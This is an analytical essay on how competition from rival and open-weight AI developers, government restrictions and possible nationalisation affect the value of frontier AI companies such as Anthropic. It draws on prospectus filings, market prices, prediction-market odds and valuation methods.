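The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is that a transformative system could speed up research on its own successor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which a developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Because the research keeps accelerating, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only about three.

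A rival following the same path three months behind would be halfway when the leader finished, and the gap between what their systems can do could be enormous. Faster research widens that gap but doesn't lengthen the lead, because the rival would speed up too and still finish three months later. To lengthen its lead, the leader has to use those three months to get something the rival can't get later, such as scarce chips, long contracts with customers or patents on what its system discovers. It could also keep its best system for its own research and sell only weaker ones, which would leave rivals less to copy.

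Having more customers may be another advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, could train them directly on users' feedback. A popular model would then improve faster than an unpopular one. An earlier Interconnects discussion of open models argued that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so by the time followers catch up with one, customers have already moved on.

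Gan's estimate of the commercial advantage is fairly modest. In the model, a developer that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the market, compared with 33% if all three were level. The same formula gives about 38% for a three-month lead. Gan set the strength of this effect to make the developers in the model put half their computing into research, so the percentages are illustrative and not drawn from market data.

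### How rivals catch up

Rivals can look at what a new model does, work out how the developer probably achieved it, and reproduce the method. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes this as a cycle in which one developer finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then the others identify the main advances and close the gap.

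Rivals can also copy a model more directly by distillation, training their own model on its outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate about 16 million exchanges with Claude. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training Kimi K3 on such data.

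Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, doubts that distillation works well for long tasks. A distilled model learns from situations that the original model reached, so it has no example to follow after its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong at least once in about 10% of tasks with ten steps, but in 63% of tasks with a hundred. Developers also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which is the most useful material to copy. A rival can still distil the basics and then train the model by trial and error to recover from its mistakes, so these obstacles probably delay imitation more than they prevent it.

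Staff who move to a competitor take knowledge with them. Gertz and Kilcrease mention pay offers of hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta's experience suggests that such offers aren't enough to put a company in first place, but one well-informed researcher may save a competitor months of failed experiments.

A rival does the most damage to the leader's prices by releasing open weights. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, so customers need pay little more than the cost of renting the chips. Giving away an expensive model can still make commercial sense. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because it had run out of computing capacity. Before the weights were published, Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that other companies could run the model on their own machines once it was released,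 which could spread it much further than Moonshot's capacity allowed.

### How long leads lasted in 2026

By most measurements, the best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index and counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and the release of an open model that matches it. The gap was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 days for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4. Moonshot had unveiled K3.1 Pro twelve days earlier, so its capability was only about 52 days behind. But the gap starts growing again as soon as a model is out, and by December 3 it had reached 93 days.

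American open models were further behind. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, matched a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

Cloutier and colleagues find that open models are catching up with closed ones faster. They divide recent history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. That time roughly halved from one era to the next. It was 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began in September 2024. In the present era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Three eras are very few points for a trend, and the result depends on which model marks the start of each. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out around the same time as Opus 4.5 and was stronger on their tests.

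Public tests probably make the followers look better than they are, because developers can train models specifically for those tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their combined tests.

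These measurements also start when a developer releases a model, which may be long after training ended. Cloutier and colleagues give a delay of 218 days for GPT-4 and estimate 114 days for the model behind Fable 5. A developer can use an unreleased model for its own research, so its real lead may be several months longer than the public one, but it earns nothing from customers from that model until release.

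Leads among the closed developers were even shorter. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place from OpenAI on February 19, 2026, and OpenAI took it back with GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later. The margins were well within the index's error, so the two companies were close to level. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the previous era. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro even scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). By December 3 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was in front.

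On this evidence, the three-month row of the table fairly describes a lead over open-weight models at the end of 2026, and a lead over the nearest closed rival may be shorter. The same may not be true of a transformative system, particularly if its developer keeps it private.

### Prices and profit margins

At least once, a developer close behind the leader has pushed prices down very sharply. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. The models had similar reasoning ability, but DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $60.

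Kimi K3 was less of a bargain. Taboga compares what it cost to run several models through the same set of tests, which allows for the fact that some models use many more tokens than others:

| Model (July 2026) | Cost of the full set of tests |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $712 |

Kimi K3 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 and cost 35% less. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was about five points behind the best closed model on the same index but cost an eighth as much as Fable 5. Gertz and Kilcrease note that the price of a token has stayed fairly steady while models have improved enormously, so the price of any given level of ability has fallen sharply. To keep charging the same price, a developer therefore has to keep improving its models.

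Many customers have switched where it is easy to do so. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to whichever model a customer chooses. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of its traffic in January 2026 and 23% in July. The traffic to these models still almost tripled over those six months, because OpenRouter's total traffic grew nearly eightfold.

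Most customers switch models less readily than OpenRouter's. A company that uses Claude has connected it to its own software, set up permissions and trained its staff, and a bank may want a supplier it can sue. Moonshot had annual revenue of about $300 million in June, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year, more than 200 times as much. Similar test scores don't bring similar sales, at least not quickly. But a large enough saving can persuade a customer to switch. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

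Market prices also suggest that the leaders have some protection. In the three days around Kimi K3's release, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while contracts tied to the future value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 2% and 5%. Taboga argues that Zhipu and MiniMax fell further because they sold much the same thing as Moonshot and had little else to offer. A general fall in chip shares and the war between the United States and Iran also affected prices on those days, so the exact figures don't mean very much.

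In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. That figure would be close to zero if competition had already pushed prices down to the cost of running the models. But in the third quarter, Anthropic's operating loss was about 3% of revenue.

Anthropic earns a lot on its current models and spends nearly all of it on staying ahead. If a rival had forced it to halve its prices in the first half of the year, and usage had not risen, it would have had about $5.7 billion left after serving its customers, less than the $9.7 billion it spent on research computing. It could have covered its running costs but not the cost of its next models, and would then have lost its lead.

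### Four markets a developer might end up in

Gertz and Kilcrease focus mainly on national security, but they describe several ways the market could develop, each with different implications for owners.

One developer might achieve an AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody catches up. The winner would then be worth 1,000, as in the bottom row of the table, and every other developer's investors would lose nearly everything. An investor with equal stakes in all four would do well, since the combined value at the start, 909, is the highest in the table. However, owners might not keep that value. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that society would depend heavily on such a company and that the government would struggle to regulate it. This would give a government a good reason to take the company over.

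At the other extreme, fast followers could copy each advance so cheaply that models become a commodity. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts this and compares today's developers with early railway and electricity companies, which built infrastructure at great cost while most of the value went to its users. The owners would be near the top row, with 100 or less. Gertz and Kilcrease add that the leaders would then have little reason to pay for the next generation of models, which might slow everyone down, including the followers.

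The market might also split, with cheap models that have perhaps 80% of the ability at 10% of the price taking most everyday work, and the best models selling only to customers with unusually hard problems. If three quarters of the lead's profit came from everyday work, even a permanent lead would be worth about 250 to the developer instead of 1,000. The leaders could also sell cheap models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do, but the margins would be thin.

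Gertz and Kilcrease think the most likely result is a market with a few strong companies, because training a leading model costs too much for many others to join. This is close to the case where four developers take turns, which is worth 325 to each before research costs. The companies would not necessarily be equal. Google makes its own chips and runs its own data centres, while Anthropic pays Google for computing, so Google could cut prices further than Anthropic before losing money.

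The 2026 figures best fit a mixture of the last two possibilities. Anthropic's margin on serving customers is too high for a commodity business, but OpenRouter traffic shows how quickly usage can shift at the cheaper end of the market.

### Private and state-backed rivals

A private rival eventually has to satisfy its investors, so it can sell below cost to win customers for a few years, but then it must raise prices, find new money or leave the market. A developer can sue the rival for stealing trade secrets, merge with it, or buy it. Investors worried about which private company will win can own shares in several.

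A rival backed by a foreign state may never need to make a profit. Its government could fund its research for military reasons, keep foreign developers out of its home market, and subsidise cheap exports indefinitely. Suppose serving a customer costs 20 and funding the next model costs another 30 per customer. Private developers would then need to charge about 50 to survive. A subsidised rival could charge 15 and stay in business, so the private developers would have to match that price at a loss or lose the customer.

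Chinese rivals are not necessarily state-backed. Moonshot is a start-up that was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. But their customers may not care much about the distinction because, as Taboga notes, Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. Many banks, hospitals and government departments will avoid such a supplier even if it is cheap, which protects the American developers' most valuable business. Running the open weights on a local server deals with some of these worries but leaves nobody to hold responsible when something goes wrong.

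The US government also gives American owners help against foreign rivals that it would not give them against each other. Export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and on April 23, 2026 the White House announced an initiative against the distillation of American models. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend limiting Chinese companies' access to the US market where the security risk justifies it. The protection is weaker outside the US, and Chinese companies already sell cloud computing in emerging markets, typically for less than Western companies charge.

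### How rivalry and government action affect each other

If China seemed about to build a transformative system first, the US government might take over American developers. It might combine their chips and staff in a single project, as Aschenbrenner predicted. Or it might lift restrictions or offer subsidies to help private developers catch up, so competition with China could hurt or help their owners.

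Suppose a foreign rival has a 40% chance of catching up with a developer, and the chance that the government takes over the developer is 15% if the rival catches up and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a takeover is then 9% (0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5%), and in two thirds of takeovers the rival has already caught up. In those cases the developer's shares would already have fallen, which would reduce any compensation at market value.

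A domestic rival could also hurt the other developers. If one company pulled far enough ahead to look like a monopoly, Congress might write a law that covered all of them. Developers that had fallen behind their rivals and had large computing bills might need a government bailout on terms like AIG's.

Restrictions, by contrast, give rivals time. The 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's best models in June would have used up 30% of a 64-day lead. Limits on research can do similar harm more slowly. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the share of its computing devoted to research arrives about four months later. If its two rivals carry on as before, its chance of winning the market falls from 33% to about 27%.

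The government can avoid changing the order of the race by treating all developers alike, but it can regulate only those within its reach. Under a White House accord of September 29, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) accepted safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the developers work. A stricter version might slow the five equally, but Moonshot, which is not part of the accord, would then gain on all of them.

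Once a foreign developer has published the weights of a similarly capable model, keeping the American model off the market protects the public much less, and Gertz and Kilcrease make the same point about export controls when foreign substitutes are widely available. The government would then have a good reason to lift the restriction. The American developer could sell its model again, but customers who had switched might not come back, and it could no longer charge extra for being ahead of competitors.

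## How likely the risks are: evidence from filings, markets and forecasts

No government has yet nationalised a leading AI developer, so investors have no past cases from which to calculate the chance. They have to estimate it from company filings, market prices and forecasts. Developers have already faced restrictions and rivals, so these sources contain more evidence about those risks than about nationalisation.

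### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks, which is unusual for a share offering, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In a passage that Stanciuc quotes, the company writes that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". It thinks this criticism could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts, or visa trouble for its staff, but it expects to continue its political advocacy.

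Anthropic also lists its current disputes with Washington, including the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and the possible return of Commerce Department export controls. Antitrust authorities might examine its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports on a version of the prospectus that Reuters saw in early October, before its publication. In it, Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February order to federal agencies and the Pentagon's designation. Nolan adds that customers might delay purchases, cancel them, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

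Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. In June, Axios put the company ahead of OpenAI and xAI in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), but said the lead "could be fleeting", particularly with Google planning to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. By October, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, when several of its models were unpopular.

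Accounts of Anthropic's prospectus differ on nationalisation. Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have left out the risk that the government seizes control cheaply. Both could be right, since a general warning about nationalisation need not cover a cheap seizure.

That method relies on two special shares. A trust will hold one, which lets it appoint most of Anthropic's directors, and a company owned by the founders will hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes. Neither share has any claim on the company's profits. To control an ordinary company with 100 million shares at $2 each, the government would have to buy 51% of them for $102 million, but it could control Anthropic by taking just the two special shares. A court would probably award some compensation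 for them, because control has value, but perhaps far less than the company's full value.

The other shareholders would keep their shares and might struggle to win compensation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may already put its mission ahead of profit. Porcaro expects shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, and a court might be sceptical of such a novel seizure. He doesn't expect a seizure soon. But the $1.5 trillion cost of buying Anthropic is one of the main obstacles to a takeover, and this method would avoid most of that cost if it worked.

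### Why the warnings carry no probabilities

US law requires a company that sells shares to describe the important risks, but not to estimate how likely they are. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a prospectus that misstates or omits something important. Courts are more forgiving of an optimistic forecast if the company put specific warnings beside it. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include even remote risks without giving probabilities that might turn out to be wrong. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn that policy changes could affect them.

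Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. In the prospectus, Anthropic says only that AI "could" pose such a risk, which is consistent with a probability of 20% or one in a million.

Warnings are more informative when they describe something that has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing a security risk as hypothetical when it had found a flaw that exposed users' data. Since then, companies have had more reason to disclose past problems. Anthropic's prospectus confirms that the federal government interfered with the company's business at least twice in 2026, in February and in June, which is much better evidence about restrictions than the number of pages of warnings.

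SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June and warned in its prospectus that publicity about Elon Musk could help or harm its relationships with customers and regulators. Anthropic's political warnings are more specific, perhaps because it had more disputes to describe. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would be more useful, because they sell similar products but only Anthropic has been labelled a supply-chain risk. But OpenAI had not published a prospectus by September, when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how OpenAI's lawyers would handle the risk factors.

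### How an event study works

An event study measures how much a piece of news changed a share price. Researchers first estimate how the share usually moves with the rest of the market. Suppose it tends to move one and a half times as much as the market. If the market falls by 2% on the day of the news, the share should fall by 3%. If it falls by 7% instead, researchers attribute the other 4 percentage points to the news, provided this is large compared with the share's normal daily movements.

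For news about a possible takeover or restriction, the remaining fall is approximately

fall in value = rise in probability × share of value lost if the event happens.

The last term is one minus the recovery fraction. A 4% fall in price could mean that investors now see a takeover as 4 percentage points more likely and expect to lose everything if it happens. They could also see it as 8 points more likely and expect to lose half, or 40 points more likely and expect to lose a tenth.

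A second measurement can separate the two numbers. If the chance of a takeover on a prediction market, where people bet on future events, rose by 8 percentage points at the same moment, the implied loss would be half the company's value. Researchers can also measure the fall in the share price when the takeover happens, but this will understate the loss if investors expected it. Suppose a company would be worth 100 with no takeover risk, a takeover would leave its owners with 50, and investors think a takeover is 60% likely. The shares already trade at 70, so when the takeover happens they fall to 50, a drop of 29%, even though the owners have lost half of the original 100.

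### What prices did in 2025 and 2026

Researchers could not run an ordinary event study of Anthropic's shares in June 2026 because the shares didn't start trading publicly until November 19. Even private prices would have been hard to interpret. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale on June 1, Trump confirmed the talk of public stakes on June 5, Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on June 9, and the Commerce Department issued its order on June 12. An investor who changed a bid in that period could have been reacting to any of these events.

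The closest substitute is FutureSearch's pair of forecasts, in which most of the added risk disappeared once the controls ended. People outside the company noticed the danger. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk."

Over a longer period, Anthropic's value rose by about 55%, from $965 billion in a private funding round in May to $1.5 trillion at the November offering price. The threat of government action didn't stop investors from paying more, but it may have reduced how much more they paid. Nobody knows how much better business prospects alone would have raised the value. If they would have raised it by 75%, other factors left the final value about 11% lower than it would otherwise have been. If they would have raised it by only 55%, other factors had no net effect.

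DeepSeek's release of R1 on January 20, 2025 caused a much more visible movement, though mainly in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. The movement came a week later, so an event study of the release date alone would have missed it. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in value. Alphabet fell by about 4%, while Meta rose by about 2%.

Investors seem to have feared that developers would need fewer chips, which is different from fearing that a leading developer would lose its customers. OpenAI had no listed shares, but at the end of March it agreed to raise money at a valuation of $300 billion, up from $157 billion the previous October. The largest technology companies kept increasing their spending on data centres, so the fall in Nvidia's share price was a poor forecast of demand for chips.

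The 2% fall in contracts tied to Anthropic's future value, around the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, is more direct evidence about rival developers. If investors expected a successful rival to halve the company's value, that fall would imply a rise of 4 percentage points in the probability of one. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic's value in prediction markets fell by about 4% after news of its slower growth in the third quarter. Traders therefore seem to have reacted more to the slower growth than to the release of a strong competing model, although other news also affected prices in July.

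### How investors priced Anthropic's shares

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for between $70 and $78, but strong demand pushed the final price up to $83, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The company raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

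These buyers had access to 90 pages of warnings and still paid more than Anthropic had planned to ask. They can hardly have expected the government to seize the company soon without compensation. But the price doesn't show whether they thought the chance of a takeover was 1% or 20%, because it also depended on how much profit and compensation they expected.

Constantin reports that the shares opened 34% higher the next morning. First-day jumps are common, partly because banks set the offering price low enough to be sure of selling all the shares, and the threat from the government had not changed enough overnight to explain this one. A takeover risk that lowered the value by 12% would be easy to miss among price movements this large.

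Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* also shows why a question about a company's "IPO valuation" has to specify which price counts. On November 4, traders there gave a 65.5% chance to a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, and 7% to one between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. The offering price put Anthropic at about the bottom of the first range, and the opening price the next day briefly put it in the second.

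### What forecasters mean by nationalisation

Wording matters even more in forecasts of nationalisation. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet with play money. One of its markets, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, gives separate odds for "hard" and "soft" nationalisation by January 1, 2030.

A company meets the hard definition if the US government acquires a majority of its ownership and votes. It can also qualify if the government has comprehensive control, for example if most of these conditions hold:

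- its staff are federal employees with security clearances
- the government appoints or approves its executives
- its research is classified and belongs to the government
- the government is the only legal distributor of its products

The soft definition includes every hard nationalisation. A company also meets it if the federal government oversees at least two of three areas: management, operations and finance. Any one condition is enough for an area to count. In management, the government could have permanent liaisons with broad authority or appoint two voting board members. In operations, it could require licences for large training runs, approval of foreign customers, or cybersecurity measures stricter than the industry's usual rules. In finance, it could own more than 25% of the voting shares, hold special shares with a veto, cap investors' profits, or require the company to share profits.

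The table gives the odds in September 2025, before the events of 2026. Its last two columns convert these odds into yearly rates, assuming a constant rate over the 4.3 years to 2030.

| Company | Soft by 2030 | Hard by 2030 | Soft, per year | Hard, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 49% | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 15% | 6% |
| Google DeepMind | 39% | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| xAI | 56% | 30% | 17% | 8% |
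| Any leading developer | 78% | 47% | 30% | 14% |

The looser definition, which includes soft nationalisation, doubles the estimate for Anthropic from 25% to 50%. But investors might lose little in a soft nationalisation. A government that put permanent liaisons in the company and imposed strict cybersecurity rules would meet the definition, even if the owners kept nearly all the profit. The 50% is therefore not the chance that investors lose the company.

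Some much more expensive events would not count as either hard or soft nationalisation. Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake falls just short of the majority ownership needed for a hard nationalisation. It meets a condition only in finance, so it would count as a soft one only if it came with something more, such as two board seats. Sam Altman's suggested 5% stake would have even less effect on the odds. The June export controls arguably met the condition on foreign customers while they lasted, but a soft nationalisation of Anthropic would also have required a condition in another area.

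Porcaro's cheap seizure is also hard to classify. The government would have a majority of Anthropic's votes but almost none of its economic value, and it could appoint the executives without classifying the research or making the staff federal employees. That looks like soft nationalisation under Manifold's rules, but shareholders might see it as much more severe because they would have lost all influence over the company's profits.

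The odds for individual companies also imply that their risks of nationalisation are linked. If the four named companies' chances of hard nationalisation were independent, there would be a 66% chance that the government took over at least one of them. Traders put the chance of at least one takeover at only 47%, even though that figure covers other developers too. They may expect the government to take over several companies at once, perhaps in a single national project, or to take over none. In that case, buying shares in every developer would protect an investor much less than the number of companies suggests. Or traders may not have checked whether the odds were consistent.

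These figures deserve only modest weight. Total trading came to about 8,300 units of play money, and Manifold gives each new user 1,000. Traders lose no real money if they are wrong, and even a correct bet on 2030 ties up their play money for years. People who bet on this question may also worry about AI more than most investors do. The rules create a smaller bias in the other direction, because an outcome still unclear after January 2030 counts as "no".

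### Converting a forecast into a yearly rate

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability *P* that something will happen within *n* years. If the yearly chance *h* is constant, the event fails to happen each year with probability 1 − *h*, and it fails to happen in all *n* years with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. That has to equal 1 − *P*, so

*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

A 10% probability over five years converts to an annual probability of 1 − 0.9^0.2, or about 2.1%. Dividing 10% by five gives 2%, which is close enough, but division is inaccurate for large probabilities. Manifold's 78% chance of at least one soft nationalisation over 4.3 years converts to 30% a year, whereas division gives only 18%.

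Forecasts also change as time passes without the event. If the constant rate behind the traders' 25% for Anthropic was right, and nothing else had changed, the chance of a hard nationalisation by 2030 would have fallen to about 19% by December 2026 because fewer years were left. The Pentagon dispute and talk of public stakes would presumably have pushed it back up. An investor who used the old 25% for the remaining three years would be assuming a higher yearly rate than the traders did.

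A constant annual rate is a simplifying assumption. The same 10% over five years could be made up of 1% in each of the first two years, then 2%, 3% and about 3.4%. Rising rates seem more plausible for takeovers, because governments will probably care more about a system as it becomes more powerful. Manifold's market gives only the total for 2030, which doesn't show whether the risk is steady or comes mostly in 2029. Similar questions with earlier deadlines would help show the timing. If traders gave 5% by the end of 2027 and 25% by the end of 2029, they would expect most of the risk to fall in 2028 and 2029.

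Anthropic's rate of about 6% a year seems high compared with Mahdavi's estimate of about 4% a year for oil when oil prices were very high. Governments could be more tempted to seize AI than oil, especially for military reasons, but American courts would still require compensation for an outright seizure. That rate of 6% is probably too high for a takeover that meets the hard definition, but perhaps not for one that leaves owners with little control.

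The short history of AI developers is weak evidence about the risk of nationalisation. None of five American developers was nationalised over four years, a record of 20 company-years. If each company had a 6% chance of being nationalised each year, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no nationalisations would still be about 29%. The yearly risk would have to be about 14% for that chance to fall to 5%. The record is even weaker evidence if one decision in Washington could affect all five companies.

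### Political-risk insurance

The price of political-risk insurance could provide another estimate of these risks. This insurance pays investors when a foreign government expropriates their property, stops them from taking money out of the country, or breaks certain contracts, and it can also cover war damage. Policies on shareholdings usually insure most of the money invested, often up to 90%, but not the full profits the investor hoped to make.

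Like share prices, premiums for expropriation insurance combine the probability of a loss with its size. Suppose an insurer charges 1.5% of the insured amount each year and expects to pay out half of its premiums in claims, so it expects losses of 0.75% a year. If every expropriation is a total loss, the implied yearly chance of expropriation is also 0.75%. If owners normally recover half of their loss from the government, the implied chance is 1.5%.

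Political risk insurance was designed for projects abroad, such as mines and power stations. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, part of the World Bank, insures foreign investments in developing countries, and a US government agency insures American investments overseas. Neither would protect an American AI developer against the US government. A private insurer might cover a foreign shareholder in that developer, or an American company's data centre in India, but the developer would probably struggle to get cover against its own government.

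Insurers' capacity would also be a problem. The World Bank's agency issued roughly $8 billion of guarantees in its 2024 financial year, about half a percent of Anthropic's value at the offering price. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Expropriation is a different risk, but insurers would have the same difficulty covering the loss of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

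Political-risk insurance would not cover most of the more likely losses. Expropriation cover usually excludes reasonable regulations that apply to everyone, and insurers often wait six months or more before treating a seizure as permanent. Anthropic's 19 days without its newest models would therefore probably not have qualified. The insurance also does not pay when a private rival builds a better model.

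## Putting the risks into a valuation

After estimating a probability and a recovery fraction for each risk, an investor has to turn them into a price. Most start with a discounted cash flow valuation, which adds up the present values of the company's forecast yearly profits. They can then allow for a takeover in several ways, and the choice of method can change the valuation as much as the choice of probability. They can raise the discount rate, weigh separate scenarios, apply a yearly hazard rate, or treat the state as holding an option to buy the company.

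### Raising the discount rate

The quickest way to adjust for these risks is to demand a higher return. Valuers often do this for companies in unstable countries by adding a "country risk premium" to the discount rate, though FTI Consulting's *The Three C's of Country Risk in Valuation* (2025) notes that questions remain about how to account for such risks.

Adding a few percentage points to the discount rate makes a large difference to the value of a company whose profits lie far in the future. Chan Ahn, quoted by the investment platform Webull, calculates that to justify a value of $2 trillion, Anthropic would need revenue in 2036 of about $725 billion at a discount rate of 10%, and about $950 billion at 13%. Ten years of discounting at the higher rate explain the whole 31% increase, since (1.13/1.10)¹⁰ is about 1.31.

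Suppose an investor adds those three points to the discount rate out of fear that the government will seize the company without payment. This lowers the value by as much as assuming a chance of seizure of about 2.7% each year (1 − 1.10/1.13), or 24% over ten years. An investor who thinks 24% is too high should add fewer than three points.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thinks this kind of risk does not belong in the discount rate. *The D(discount) rate is a receptacle for your hopes and fears* (Damodaran, 2016) separates going-concern risk, which raises or lowers profits while the company carries on, from truncation risk, such as nationalisation, which can end the company's life. He illustrates the difference in a later set of slides, *Regime Change and Value*, using the third year of a forecast. An investor facing going-concern risk worries that the third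 year's cash flow will differ from the forecast, while one facing truncation risk worries about "whether there will be a year 3 in the first place".

He objects that analysts who raise the discount rate for truncation still forecast profits that continue for ever, and that they usually make up the size of the increase. A higher rate also puts the risk in the wrong years. A company that earns 100 a year for ever is worth 1,000 at a discount rate of 10%. If there is a 20% chance that the government will seize it without payment in the next few weeks, and no risk after that, it is worth 800. A discount rate of 12.5% also gives 800, but it takes only about 2% off the profit due in a year and 36% off the profit due in twenty years, when the right markdown for both is 20%. An investor who used 12.5% to value an AI model that earns all its money within a year would miss nearly all of the risk.

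Some practitioners build the premium up from specific events. IHS Markit's *Country Risk Ratings* describes a model that starts with a list of events that could reduce a project's cash flow, including expropriation and changes in regulation. An analyst calculates the probability of each event and the loss it would cause, then converts these into a premium. The premium is then based on specific risks, but it suits only that project. Applying it to a project with different timing would repeat the error in the last example.

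### Giving a takeover its own branch

Damodaran prefers a decision tree. An analyst values the company as a going concern, using a discount rate that leaves out the risk of nationalisation, then estimates what the owners would have if it were nationalised. The valuation is the average of the two figures, weighted by probability.

Damodaran used this approach for Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company. He had valued it at about $1.65 trillion, and readers complained that his discount rate was too low for Saudi Arabia. He replied that Aramco was remarkably safe apart from the risk of regime change, which he treated separately. He put the chance of regime change at perhaps as much as 20% in the long term and cut the value by about 10%. Those figures imply that shareholders would keep about half of their claim after a regime change, since 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) is 0.9. Damodaran admits that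 the 10% seemed arbitrary when he first announced it, but a reader can dispute the 20% and the half separately, which a premium on the discount rate doesn't allow.

The tree has to include every outcome, with probabilities that add up to one. Damodaran criticises analysts who draw up good and bad scenarios without attaching probabilities, because the resulting range is too wide to help anyone decide.

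Most government actions don't need a separate branch in the valuation. In *Country Risk*, Damodaran (2024) calls a risk continuous when policies shift as governments come and go, as is typical of democracies, and discontinuous when change is rare but wrenching, as is more typical of dictatorships. He notes in his teaching slides that the models investors use to set discount rates suit continuous risks. On this view, the ordinary forecast should include a slightly higher tax or a few weeks of testing, with a separate branch for a seizure.

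Severe restrictions are harder to place in a valuation. When the Chinese government cracked down on its large technology companies, Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and Didi each lost more than half their market value, although their shareholders still owned them. An investor who expects something similar for AI developers should give that scenario its own branch in the valuation too.

Investors should account for competition mostly in the forecast, not the discount rate. Damodaran tells them not to raise the discount rate for risks that affect only one company, because they can spread their money across several. Diversification protects them less if the government takes over every American developer, and if that happened during a war, other shares would probably fall at the same time. That risk could justify a somewhat higher discount rate as well as a separate takeover scenario.

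### How analysts valued Anthropic

Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, valued Anthropic two days after it published its accounts. His estimate was $1.48 trillion, according to Zhitong Finance's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). He assumed revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a discount rate of 9.74%. His scenarios for 2036 revenue ranged from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion.

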